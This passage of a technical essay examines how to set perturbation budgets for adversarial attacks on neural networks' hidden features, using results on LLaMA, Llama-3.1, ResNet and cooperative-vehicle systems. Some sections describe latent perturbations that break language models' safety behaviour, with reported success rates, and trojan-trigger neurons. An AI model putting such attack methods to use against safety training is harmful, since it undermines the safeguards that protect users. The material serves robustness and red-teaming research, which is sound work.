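In LLaMA2-7B, these large values appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, so any budget tied to the maximum jumps between two neighbouring layers. In other models, such as Phi-2 and OPT, they build up gradually over many layers, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). Sun and colleagues also found them in the later layers of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, but not in a third, MAE.

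Mao and colleagues confirmed the phenomenon in October 2026 in six language models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also traced it to a single feature. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, feature 894 has a value of about 8.8 as it enters an early feed-forward network, for tokens that will develop massive activations. In the case they plot, every other input feature is below 2 in magnitude. The output reaches about 400. A budget of 1 is therefore about a ninth of the largest value entering this feed-forward network and about a four-hundredth of the largest value leaving it.

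To check that this one feature was responsible, they fed the network random numbers and moved the largest into position 894. Massive activations appeared, but not when they moved it into position 0 or 1,742 instead. They also prove that, for very large values of one input feature, the output grows with the square of that value. If this already holds approximately at 8.8, raising feature 894 by 1 would increase an output of 400 by nearly 100. An l_∞ budget of 1 allows both this change and an equal change to feature 0, because it limits only the size of each change.

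### Growth with depth

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which tends to get longer as a result. If every layer contributes an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length after L layers is L, so the length is about √L, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out. A perturbation of length 0.1 is then 5% of the stream's length after 4 layers, when that length is about 2, and 1.25% after 64 layers, when it is about 8.

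Real layers are not independent, because each one takes the current stream as its input. Its output may well point partly in the same direction as the stream, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that this makes the stream grow faster. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, the stream's length at ordinary tokens increases by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. In some other models, the length shrinks over some stretches of layers, so one has to measure the growth in each model.

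Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on ten mathematics problems and again saw the stream grow rapidly. The layers' contributions grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, they dropped sharply near the middle of the network and recovered only in the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues suggest weight decay as one explanation, since it discourages later layers from learning weights large enough to match the stream's growth.

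If later layers seem more robust when every layer is attacked with the same l_2 budget, they may really be less sensitive to perturbation, or the perturbation may just be smaller relative to the longer vectors there. Testing more prompts would not separate these explanations. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found that the length of the residual stream at a given layer varies little between inputs, which differ mostly in direction. The bias from depth is therefore much the same for every prompt and doesn't average out.

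Growth also depends on the network's design. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes two ways of damping it: scaling down each block's input by a factor that shrinks with depth, or normalising each block's output before adding it to the stream. Its own change to the scaling gives a model with 1.3 billion parameters between 4 and 100 times the usual variance in the stream, so typical activations are 2 to 10 times as large. An absolute budget carried over from the standard model would be 2 to 10 times stricter in this one.

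### What normalisation changes

Most current language models normalise the stream before each block reads it. A common method is RMSNorm, which turns feature x_j into

w_j · x_j / RMS(x),

where RMS(x) is the root mean square of all the token's features and w_j is a learned multiplier, the gain. Multiply every x_j by c and RMS(x) grows by c too, so the result stays the same (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). One can therefore multiply everything that enters the residual stream by c, and the model will compute the same function without any compensating change in the weights that read from it.

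Normalisation makes the rescaling argument easier to apply, and it also changes the effect of a perturbation. If we add δ to the residual stream x, the next block responds to δ relative to RMS(x). A change of 0.1 in one feature is substantial when the root mean square is 0.5 and slight when it is 5. A fixed absolute budget therefore allows a relative change that depends on the layer and the token.

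The token can matter even more than the layer. In LLaMA2-7B each token has 4,096 features, so a token with one activation of 2,622 has a root mean square of at least 2,622 / √4,096, or about 41. Changing one of its ordinary features by 0.2 shifts the normalised value by less than 0.005, before the gain is applied. At a token whose root mean square is 0.4, the same change shifts it by about 0.5. An attack with one budget for all tokens would change the normalised values very little at the first token of a passage, where LLaMA2-7B has massive activations, and a lot at the others.

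McClendon and colleagues have some direct evidence for this conversion. The gradient's length measures how much a tiny perturbation can change the loss, and theory predicts that normalisation makes it shrink in proportion to 1/RMS(x), so multiplying the two should give a constant. They removed large activations one at a time, without retraining, and found that the product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. However, the range they tested was narrow, because removing the single largest activation changed the root mean square by only about 5%.

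Perturbing the features right after normalisation, where they have a standard size, removes the differences in overall length between layers and tokens, but it does not give an absolute budget a fixed meaning. The gain w_j comes next, and multiplying all the gains by c while dividing the following weights by c leaves the function unchanged, so the features after the gain have no fixed scale. Normalisation also sets only the overall size of a token's features, so individual features can still differ widely. The values of about 8.8 and below 2 reported by Mao and colleagues, for example, occur side by side in a normalised vector.

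The residual connection carries a perturbation δ past each block unchanged. If δ has length 1 and the residual stream has length 10 where δ is added, the change is 10%. If the stream has grown to length 50 by a later layer, δ itself is 2% of it, plus any changes the blocks in between have made in response to δ. With the same ε, an early perturbation is therefore larger relative to the stream when it is added, and it passes through more blocks that might amplify it.

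Batch normalisation is common in image classifiers such as ResNet152. When the trained network is in use, it divides each feature by a standard deviation stored during training, regardless of the size of the current input, and then multiplies the result by the gain. Before the gain is applied, a change of 0.01 becomes 0.1 in a feature whose stored standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.001 in one where it is 10.

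### The same problem with flat minima

Researchers had already met this problem when studying network weights. A popular hypothesis holds that networks generalise well to new data when training ends in a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly increase the loss. One measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is the largest increase in loss within a ball of radius ε around the trained weights. Finding that increase is the same problem as finding an adversarial attack on hidden features, except that the weights are perturbed instead.

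Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used rescaling to show that measures of a minimum's sharpness can take almost any value. In a ReLU network with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they multiply θ₁ by α and divide θ₂ by α, which leaves the function unchanged. If the permitted changes form a ball of radius ε, choosing α = ε/‖θ₁‖ gives the first layer's weights length ε. A permitted change can then set them all to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input. The minimum therefore counts as very sharp, though the rescaled network generalises exactly as well as the original. Measures based on curvature have a similar weakness, since an α of 0.1 multiplies the curvature with respect to the first layer's weights by 100.

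The same construction works for hidden features. A feature-space attacker with budget ε can erase the features completely if c is chosen so that h has length ε, but can achieve nothing if c is very large.

Dinh and colleagues also apply their point to adversarial examples. How strongly a network's output responds to small changes in the input depends on how the input was preprocessed, for example by standardising or whitening it. They conclude that judging a network by this response means little unless one first explains the choice of input space. Anyone who sets a budget for hidden features should likewise explain the choice of feature space.

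Researchers responded with several measures of flatness that stay the same when one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) proposes one such measure and reports that minima that are flatter by this measure generalise better. The hypothesis that flatness leads to good generalisation also had a problem unrelated to scale. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found settings where flatness provably implies good generalisation, and others where some of the flattest networks generalise badly.

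### What rescaling leaves undecided

The rescaling argument shows that an absolute budget on hidden features is arbitrary unless something outside the network fixes their scale. It does not determine what to use instead, because several ways of measuring a perturbation pass the test in the two-feature example and give different thresholds.

| How one measures the smallest successful perturbation | Features (2, 1) | Both features × 10 | Only the second × 10 |
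|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any feature | 0.5 | 5 | 0.91 |
| The same, as a share of the largest feature | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| l_2 length, as a share of the features' l_2 length | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Change in each feature, as a share of its own value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Rescaling the whole layer doesn't change any of the three relative measures, but only the last is also unaffected by rescaling a single neuron. The last is still not necessarily the best choice, because many features are exactly zero after ReLU, and a budget proportional to each feature's value would allow no change to them.

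Different networks have different symmetries, so requiring more invariance doesn't settle how to measure a perturbation. In a transformer with RMSNorm, one can fold the gains into the weights that follow and then rotate the whole residual stream without changing the function, as long as one also rotates the weights that read from it and write to it. Rotation preserves l_2 length but not l_∞ size. For example, rotating a perturbation of (0.1, 0.1) by 45 degrees gives (0.14, 0), which exceeds an l_∞ budget of 0.1. So a measure that suits ReLU neurons, where each coordinate has its own meaning, can depend on an arbitrary choice of axes in the residual stream.

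An absolute limit is right in some cases, such as when a phone sends features to a server over a radio link that adds interference of a fixed strength. If the phone doesn't adjust the features' size before sending them, a network with features ten times larger is harder to disturb. The two networks in the example would then differ in practice, although they compute the same function. An engineer could even use rescaling as a defence, up to the transmitter's power limit.

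## The case for scaling the budget to the layer's activations

Rescaling a layer changes what an absolute budget means, so the obvious remedy is to state the budget in a unit that scales with the layer. A limit of 10% of the activations' length is still 10% after every activation has grown tenfold. The budget could also be based on each feature's standard deviation, its place in its own distribution, or the correlations between features. In the small example below, one of these units lets a feature move twenty times as far as another unit does.

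### A fraction of the activation norm

The simplest relative budget is

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ‖h‖₂,

where ρ is a fraction such as 0.1. Casper and colleagues used a budget of this kind to find the best layer of a text classifier for latent adversarial training. They set the limit to a fixed proportion of the activation norm in each batch, so that the adversary would be comparably strong at every layer.

In a transformer with RMSNorm, scaling the budget to the layer's activations limits the ratio ‖δ‖/‖h‖, and the next block's response is roughly proportional to that ratio. A network also can't weaken the perturbation's effect by making its activations larger, as Goodfellow and colleagues' networks did, because the permitted perturbation grows with them.

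A budget set as a fraction of the length of h has a weakness when features differ in size. For example, if h = (2, 0.1), its length is about 2, so a 10% budget allows a change of length 0.2, which an attacker can apply entirely to one feature. If the two features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.05 over ordinary inputs, that change is a fifth of a standard deviation for the first feature but four standard deviations for the second, far outside its usual variation.

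Multiplying the second feature by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. The features become (2, 1), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A 10% budget now allows a change of 0.22, which is 0.45 standard deviations of the second feature, about a ninth as many as before. So the norm budget still depends on the scale of individual neurons.

### Noise as long as the activations

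A relative budget can also be implicit in how a study normalises its noise. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* rescales its random noise δ before adding it to the activations h, and does so for each token of the model's reply. The rescaling is

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across the features of a single vector, so δ′ has the same mean and standard deviation as h. Since the squared length of any vector with d features is d(μ² + σ²), δ′ is also the same length as h. The normalisation is therefore equivalent to choosing ρ = 1, a budget of 100%, although the paper describes its perturbation as parameter-free.

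The paper also refers to "minor latent shifts", but whether they are minor is debatable. If the features average about zero, a random vector is nearly at right angles to h. Adding a random vector as long as h gives a sum about 1.41 times as long as h, pointing about 45 degrees away from it. After RMSNorm, the original pattern has about 71% of its former strength, and the noise is equally strong.

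Random noise as long as h may disturb the model less than its length suggests, because the noise is spread over thousands of directions and the model may be sensitive to only a few of them. With 4,096 features, such noise typically moves h along any given direction by 1/√4,096 of h's length, or 1.6%. This argument does not apply to the paper's second attack, which replaces the random noise with the sign of a gradient, normalised in the same way, so that the whole length goes in a harmful direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate at the most vulnerable layer was 41% with random noise and 82% with the gradient.

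The paper's comparison with unnormalised noise is a good argument for scaling. The comparison measures perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model.

| Model | No noise | Noise scaled to the activations | Unscaled noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 1,211 | 1,542 | 73,268 |
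| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 886 | 702 | 623,489 |

The noise initially has a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, and presumably still does in the last column. Noise of that size barely affected the Qwen models but made the Llama models produce gibberish, as one would expect if Llama's activations are much smaller. The Llama figures without noise are oddly high for fluent text, so only comparisons within each row are very informative.

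### Standard deviations and correlations

A whitened budget corrects for the scale of each neuron. The perturbation is

δ = σ ⊙ z, with ‖z‖ ≤ ε,

where σ now holds each feature's standard deviation over a set of inputs, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors feature by feature. With ε = 0.2, the second feature in the example may move by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. This is 0.2 standard deviations, where the 10% norm budget allowed 4. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its values and its σ by the same factor, so the limit remains 0.2 standard deviations.

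Casper and colleagues tried this budget because pixels have comparable distributions and neurons may not. They estimated σ within each training batch. A neuron that happens to be constant in the batch has σ = 0, which would stop the adversary from changing it at all, so they added a minimum α. Their printed formula applies the minimum to the product of σ and the perturbation. Taken literally, that would turn every negative change into a positive one, and a floor on σ is surely what they need:

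δ_i = max(σ_i, α) · z_i.

The floor is an absolute number, so it brings back some dependence on scale. With α = 0.1, the second feature could move by 0.02, or 0.4 standard deviations. Multiplying that feature by 10 raises its σ to 0.5, which is above the floor, and the limit falls to 0.2 standard deviations. If α were a fraction of the layer's median σ, rescaling the whole layer would at least leave the limits unchanged in standard deviations. In their experiments, whitening made no clear difference to the results.

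Dividing each feature by its own spread still ignores the way features vary together. The Mahalanobis length, a standard tool in statistics, takes this into account:

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ≤ ε²,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. If the features are uncorrelated, this is just the whitened budget under the l_2 norm. Suppose instead that the two features in the example have a correlation of 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. With ε = 0.2, an attacker may raise both by 0.195 standard deviations, but may raise one and lower the other by only 0.045 each. The whitened budget would allow 0.14 each in both cases. So the Mahalanobis budget is strict about combinations of values that rarely occur, even when each value is ordinary by itself.

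It is also unaffected by any invertible linear change of coordinates. Imagine a phone that multiplies its features by a matrix A before sending them to a server, which multiplies by A⁻¹ on arrival. A perturbation δ of the original features corresponds to Aδ on the radio link, and the covariance there is AΣAᵀ. The squared Mahalanobis length on the link is

(Aδ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Aδ) = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ,

the same as before. Rescaling a layer, rescaling a neuron and rotating a transformer's residual stream are all special cases.

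Estimating Σ requires a lot of data. With 2,048 features, Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries. With fewer than 2,049 examples, some directions show no variation, so Σ⁻¹ does not exist. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, but like the floor on σ, this gives up exact invariance.

### Scaling each element, and the search along with it

A budget can also take its scale from the current activations, without any statistics from other inputs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, study cooperating vehicles whose sensors and encoders differ, so their features come in different sizes. Instead of one fixed limit for every feature, Wang and colleagues use

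|δ_i| ≤ ε · max(|f_i|, mean|f|),

where f is the receiving car's own feature map and the mean runs over all its elements. The mean keeps the limit above zero where f_i is zero. With the example's (2, 0.1) as f and ε = 0.1, the first feature may move by 0.2 and the second by 0.105, or 2.1 standard deviations.

Rescaling does not affect this budget if both cars' features grow by the same factor. If only the sender's features grew tenfold and the receiver's software scaled them back down on arrival, the limit would not change, but a permitted perturbation would have a tenth of its former effect.

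Wang and colleagues also found that scaling the budget isn't enough if the attack's step size stays uniform. They first ran PGD with 50 steps, each 2.5/50 of the average limit, as earlier attacks on shared features had done. They compared this with random noise drawn from the same budget, and then with PGD whose steps were 2.5/50 of each element's own limit. Average precision on two of the systems, HEAL and STAMP, was as follows (lower means more damage).

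| System and budget | No attack | Random noise | PGD, uniform steps | PGD, steps scaled per element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL, ε = 1.0 | 0.866 | 0.744 | 0.822 | 0.373 |
| STAMP, ε = 1.0 | 0.899 | 0.716 | 0.727 | 0.217 |
| HEAL, ε = 1.5 | 0.866 | 0.400 | 0.754 | 0.293 |
| STAMP, ε = 1.5 | 0.899 | 0.342 | 0.537 | 0.158 |

PGD did worse than random noise, even though it uses gradients, because its steps were too small for the features with large limits. Between 79% and 91% of the features were zero, so the average limit was tiny, but the objects that the attacker wanted to hide were where features and limits were large. PGD's fifty uniform steps could change a feature by at most 2.5 times the average limit. If a feature's limit was ten times the average, PGD could use at most a quarter of it, while random noise could use all of it.

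Anyone who read only the uniform-step column would have wrongly concluded that both systems were fairly robust. With a whitened budget, an easy way to avoid this mistake is to run PGD on z instead of δ, because a uniform step in z moves each feature in proportion to its standard deviation.

### Quantile budgets

Xu, Tao and Zhang, in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, the later version of *D²B*, give a formula for their quantile budget. Let C_i(y) be the share of training images on which neuron i has a value of at most y. A neuron with value y_i may then move anywhere between

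C_i⁻¹(max(C_i(y_i) − ε, 0)) and C_i⁻¹(min(C_i(y_i) + ε, 1)).

With ε = 0.1, a neuron at its median may move between its 40th and 60th percentiles. If its values follow a normal distribution, that is 0.25 standard deviations either way. A neuron two standard deviations above its mean may fall by 0.84 standard deviations or rise to its highest value in the training images. The budget allows larger changes in the tails on the theory that the network is probably insensitive to differences between very large values.

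Because the attack of Xu and colleagues changes pixels, people can judge whether these limits keep the image natural.

Xu and colleagues first tried, unsuccessfully, a min-max budget, which is a fixed percentage of each neuron's range. That range depends only on the two most extreme training values, so one outlier image can double the perturbation allowed to a neuron on every other image. Xu and colleagues instead emphasize that the same percentage of the range can correspond to a slight visible change or a large one.

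That first attempt was not a fair test because it enforced the limits by clipping. During the search, clipping holds a neuron at its limit and stops it from influencing the pixels, but pixel changes made for other neurons could still push it past the limit. Xu and colleagues measured this in 2020 with limits of 1% of the range. Clipping left no image within the limits, and the average image reached 429% of what was allowed.

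A penalty replaced clipping. For each neuron, the penalty is the fraction of its limit that the neuron has used, raised to the 200th power and multiplied by 100,000. This is practically zero at 90% of the limit and about 13,000 at 99%. The penalty kept 97% of the images within the limits.

Xu and colleagues then compared the two budgets with this penalty applied to both. The quantile budget produced images that were structurally closer to the originals at every size. People also preferred its images, except at the smallest sizes, where the min-max budget did slightly better. The researchers attributed that exception to chance. The quantile budget is probably better, but clipping caused part of the original failure.

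#### Where to measure

The budget also depends on where in the network the perturbation is measured. Xu and colleagues examined one block of an adversarially trained ResNet152. The block adds the output of a main path to a shortcut that bypasses it, then applies ReLU. They generated images with the same budget at each of four measuring points. The table gives the average entropy, a measure of how much information the values carry, at each point.

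| Measuring point | Entropy | Catches every path | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the ReLU | 4.0 | Yes | Negative values can change unseen |
| Before the ReLU, on the sum | 5.1 | Yes | Nothing; these images looked best |
| Main path only | 5.8 | No | The shortcut has no limit |
| Main path and shortcut separately | 4.5 | Yes | Two permitted changes can add up to too much |

A ReLU outputs zero for a neuron at −5 and for one at −0.1. If the perturbation is measured after the ReLU, an attacker can therefore raise the first neuron from −5 to just below zero without using any of the budget, even though this may require large changes to the pixels. If it is measured before the ReLU, the whole increase counts against the budget.

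Entropy alone does not identify where to apply the limit. The main path's values carry the most information and look roughly normally distributed, but limiting only them leaves the shortcut unrestricted. Limiting each path separately restricts both but still lets their sum change too much. If the two paths' values are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41. A permitted rise of 0.3 on each path raises the sum by 0.6, or 0.42 of its standard deviations, which is more than the 0.3 allowed on either path. The evidence comes from only a handful of example pictures, but the reasoning is sound without them.

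When an attacker adds δ directly to the features, pixel changes hidden by a ReLU are no longer a concern, but other paths through the network still matter. If a phone sends features to a server, a budget on those features does little to limit the attacker when a shortcut carries a second, unlimited set across the same link.

#### The human study

Xu and colleagues tested 37 settings of eight attacks on ImageNet photographs, with 252 participants and 3,700 samples. For each setting, participants saw five practice pairs and then 100 test pairs, each showing a real photograph and its adversarial version for five seconds. Three people judged each pair by picking the image that looked unreal. The score is the share of judgements in which participants mistook the adversarial image for the real one, so 50% means people could not tell the two apart.

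Against the adversarially trained ResNet152, the quantile attack at a medium setting succeeded on 97% of images and scored 36%. An ordinary pixel attack limited to 2% of the pixel range scored similarly but succeeded on only 37% of images. An attack that alters colour and texture succeeded on every image and scored 4%. Against an ordinary ResNet50, where nearly every attack succeeds, the quantile attack scored 43% at the same setting.

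Xu and colleagues go too far in calling their images imperceptible. The score of 36% means that people identified the altered image nearly two times in three. If people had been guessing, the score would have been within about three points of 50%, given 300 judgements per setting. But the study does show that limits on quantiles kept images more natural than limits on pixels did at the same success rate.

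This evidence is about images, though, and applies only indirectly to perturbations of hidden features. It suggests that when an image produces the features, a small quantile change in them tends to go with a small visible change.

### Which changes each budget withstands

All these budgets withstand a rescaling of the whole layer, provided that any floor scales with it. They differ in what else they withstand.

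| Budget | Rescaling one neuron | Adding a constant to one neuron | Other linear changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the l_2 norm | No | No | Rotation only |
| Elementwise (Wang and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Share of each neuron's range | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whitened, without a floor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quantile | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | Yes | Yes, if invertible |

The third column covers a change of origin, where someone adds a constant to a feature and adjusts the next layer's biases to compensate. Adding 10 to both features in the example gives (12, 10.1). A 10% norm budget then allows a change of 1.57, or 31 standard deviations of the second feature, even though the network behaves as before. Adding a constant does not change a feature's spread, so budgets based on spread stay the same.

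The quantile budget is also unaffected, in a case the table omits, if we replace a neuron's value with any increasing function of it, such as its cube, and undo this in the next layer. Each value keeps its rank and therefore its quantile. The Mahalanobis budget is unaffected only by linear changes.

A Mahalanobis budget still works when neurons are mixed together, but a quantile budget doesn't. This difference matters more in a transformer's residual stream, where the axes are nearly arbitrary, than in a layer of ReLU neurons.

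### Outliers and rare features

Massive activations are a serious problem for norm budgets. At a token where LLaMA2-7B has an activation of 2,622, the norm is at least 2,622, so a 10% budget allows a change with a norm of at least 262. Spread evenly over 4,096 features, this is a change of about 4.1 in each, or about 20 times the median activation.

A 10% perturbation is at first a modest change to what the next block receives, because that block normalises the stream by the same inflated norm. But the massive activations in this model persist only until about layer 30, while the residual connection carries the perturbation onwards. After that, the 4.1 that the attacker added to each feature could be much larger than what remains.

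Whitening handles this case better. With the standard deviations that Sun and colleagues measured, a whitened budget of 0.2 lets the largest activation, which the model uses almost as a constant, move by 28 and a typical one by 0.06. As another safeguard, Casper and colleagues clip perturbed activations to the smallest and largest values of any neuron in the batch. If the batch contains a value of 2,622, clipping still allows very large increases in an ordinary feature.

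Rare features cause the opposite problem. Suppose that a neuron is 10 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.1, so a whitened budget of 0.2 lets it move by 0.02, which is one five-hundredth of its active value. If the neuron detects a trojan's trigger, the reference data may not contain the trigger. The neuron's standard deviation is then zero, and unless that value is given a floor, the adversary cannot change the one feature that training should have exposed. The norm budget avoids this problem because it lets the adversary apply the whole perturbation to a neuron that has never been active.

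A neuron can have a small standard deviation because its activations are on a small scale and its outgoing weights are large, which is the case that whitening corrects, or because it rarely fires. A budget scaled to the standard deviation treats both cases the same way. This assumes that features matter in proportion to how much they vary, which no one seems to have shown.

Quantile budgets can allow too much change if they are measured after the ReLU. A neuron that is zero on 95% of images is already at its 95th percentile when it is zero, so a budget of 0.1 lets it rise to its highest observed value. This is another reason to measure before the ReLU, where a neuron's inactive values can still be ranked.

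Separate limits for each neuron can also permit strange combinations of activations. Xu and colleagues sometimes saw checkerboard patterns in their images and suspected that these appeared because their limits ignored neighbouring neurons. They added a penalty for any neuron whose quantile change differed from the average around it. This largely removed the patterns and raised the human score by 6% when they measured the features on VGG16. The penalty is a rough substitute for the correlations in a Mahalanobis budget and takes much less computation.

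### Whose statistics, and what percentage

Anyone who reports a whitened, Mahalanobis or quantile budget has to say which inputs the statistics came from. Xu and colleagues use the whole training set. Using a batch is more convenient during training, because the activations change as the network learns, but the estimates are noisier. With eight examples, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter. The same input also gets a different budget depending on what else is in the batch.

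The kind of data used to compute the statistics matters more than the amount. A feature that responds to dangerous requests will hardly vary across encyclopaedia articles, so statistics from those articles would give it a tight limit. A safety test that used them would restrict the attacker most at the features it is supposed to test. Using prompts like those on which the model will be attacked avoids this, but it makes the budget specific to that attack. The norm budget and the elementwise budget have the advantage of needing only the current activations.

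Scaling may sometimes not be worth the trouble. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* reports using an absolute l_2 radius that was set on Qwen3-8B and applied unchanged to other model families. Training with a larger radius lowered the success rate of later attacks, but with clearly diminishing returns beyond 1. On this plateau, moderate differences in activation size matter little. In a model whose activations are twice as large, a radius of 2 acts like a radius of 1, so the result should be much the same. But in a model whose activations are ten times as large, it acts like a radius of 0.2, which is well short of the plateau.

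Scaling the budget to the layer's activations still requires choosing a percentage. The language-model study used 100% of the activation norm, apparently unintentionally. Wang and colleagues allowed 100% and 150% of the receiver's values, so in many places an attacker could cancel a feature completely. These budgets are much larger than the word "relative" might suggest. Casper and colleagues concede that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and hard to choose in a principled way.

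Xu and colleagues based their budget on the quantile changes caused by an ordinary pixel attack. They limited that attack to 4% of the pixel range, about 10 levels out of 255, and recorded the largest quantile change at each of three measuring points. On ResNet50 these averaged 0.62, 0.83 and 0.90, so an attack with a conventional pixel budget pushes some neurons across most of their distribution. They then allowed their own attack between 10% and 50% of those changes. At the 40% setting, their attack's quantile changes were 0.24, 0.32 and 0.35, and it was about as effective as the pixel attack, with a confidence score of 80 compared with 82. Its largest change to a single pixel was nearly three times as big, but its total l_2 change was smaller, at 7.9 compared with 10.8.

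## The case for deriving the budget from permitted input changes

Xu, Tao and Zhang calibrated their quantile budget against an ordinary pixel attack, which suggests that feature budgets in general should follow from input budgets, because a feature perturbation matters if some permitted input could cause it. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, the feature budget should allow exactly the feature changes that those pixel changes can cause. This propagated budget needs no new number, and any justification for 8/255 also applies to it.

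The feature vectors that permitted inputs produce make up the reachable set:

R(x) = { g(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

An encoder with two inputs, two features and a single linear layer, W = diag(3, 0.2), triples the first input and shrinks the second to a fifth. If the input can change by at most 0.1 in l_2 norm, the reachable features form an ellipse around the clean features, with semi-axes of 0.3 and 0.02. The smallest ball around the clean features that contains this ellipse has a radius of 0.3 and 15 times the ellipse's area, so most of the ball is unreachable. For example, raising the second feature by 0.3 would take an input change of 1.5.

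The extra room matters if the layers after the cut rely on the second feature. Suppose the output is 0.1 times the first feature plus the second. An attacker can then shift the output by at most 0.036 within the ellipse, but by up to 0.30 within the ball, about eight times as much.

The inputs define the propagated budget, so it adjusts to rescaling and to any other reversible change of coordinates, even a nonlinear one. The ellipse, δᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹δ ≤ ε², resembles the Mahalanobis budget with WWᵀ in place of the covariance matrix Σ, and the two have the same shape if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Photographs don't meet this condition, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Fine checkerboard patterns are therefore rare in the data, but an attacker with an l_2 budget can add them as easily as any other pattern of the same l_2 size.

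An exact propagated budget would make feature attacks pointless, though, because every perturbation it allows is the effect of some pixel change, and one could attack the pixels directly. Feature attacks are useful only with an approximation of R(x) that is easier to search or to prove things about, and the results then depend on how accurate the approximation is.

### Measuring the shift

The most direct approximation comes from attacking some images and seeing how far their features move:

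1. Run PGD on a set of clean images, within the image budget.
2. Feed each clean image x and its adversarial version x_adv through the encoder.
3. Record the size of the difference, ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖, in the norm that the feature budget will use.
4. Take the mean of these sizes, or a high quantile, as the feature budget.

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, set their budgets this way. For layer i, with h_i(x) as its features, they use

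ε_i ∝ mean over test images of ‖h_i(x) − h_i(x_adv)‖_∞.

The formula does not fix the budget by itself, because it gives a proportionality without the constant. The researchers applied it to image classifiers that were already adversarially trained, with pixel budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the colour datasets. On every dataset, PGD reduced accuracy more when applied to the hidden features than when applied to the pixels. The researchers concluded that the hidden layers of these networks are still highly vulnerable to small perturbations.

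The shape of the budget probably explains part of this result, because it lets every feature move as far as the one that moved most. In the example, with an l_∞ input budget of 0.1, the features can move by 0.3 and 0.02, so the reachable set is a rectangle, while the budget would be a square with 15 times its area. Whenever a feature budget contains the reachable set, the worst feature perturbation must do at least as much damage as the worst permitted image, however robust the layer is. A budget based on a mean does not contain the reachable set for every image, but with thousands of features it still allows a great many combinations that no permitted image produces. Recording each feature's shift separately would remove much of this excess.

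A second experiment by Kumari and colleagues supports this explanation. Their Latent Attack finds a harmful perturbation of the hidden features and then searches, within the pixel budget, for an image that produces approximately those features. At the best layer for each dataset, it did about as well as ordinary PGD:

| Dataset | Accuracy under Latent Attack | Accuracy under PGD on pixels |
|---|---|---|
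| MNIST | 90.78% | 92.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.46% | 47.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.87% | 23.01% |

So the hidden layers made the network little more vulnerable once the features had to come from an actual image. The search may have missed better images, since matching a whole feature map is hard, but an attacker who can only change pixels faces the same difficulty.

The measured budget worked well for training. Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on the combined losses from perturbed images and perturbed features, and recomputed ε for every batch so that the budget changed with the activations. After two epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 10-step pixel attack was 53.84%, compared with 47.12% for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and 46.99% for fine-tuning with Gaussian noise on the features. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 87.27% to 87.80%. These figures are for the best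 layer they tried. Accuracy under attack was 53.46% with an l_2 perturbation of the features instead of an l_∞ one, so the choice of norm made little difference here.

A measured shift can also supply the percentage that a relative budget lacks. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, compute for each layer

mean of ‖h(x_adv) − h(x)‖₂ / ‖h(x)‖₂

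over a batch of network traffic records, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. They use the result to decide which layers need more regularisation. It would serve equally well as ρ, the fraction of the activation norm that a feature attack may use. If permitted inputs shift a layer by 15% on average, 15% is a budget with a reason behind it.

A budget set to the mean shift is still too large for some images and too small for others. If nine images shift by 1 and a tenth shifts by 11, the mean is 2, which is twice the shift of the nine and less than a fifth of the shift of the tenth. A high quantile covers more images but is larger than necessary for those with small shifts. Alternatively, each image can have a budget equal to its own shift.

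### Multiplying by a Lipschitz constant

PGD may miss the largest shift, so a measured budget can be too small. A Lipschitz constant gives a radius that no permitted input can exceed. It is a number L such that

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

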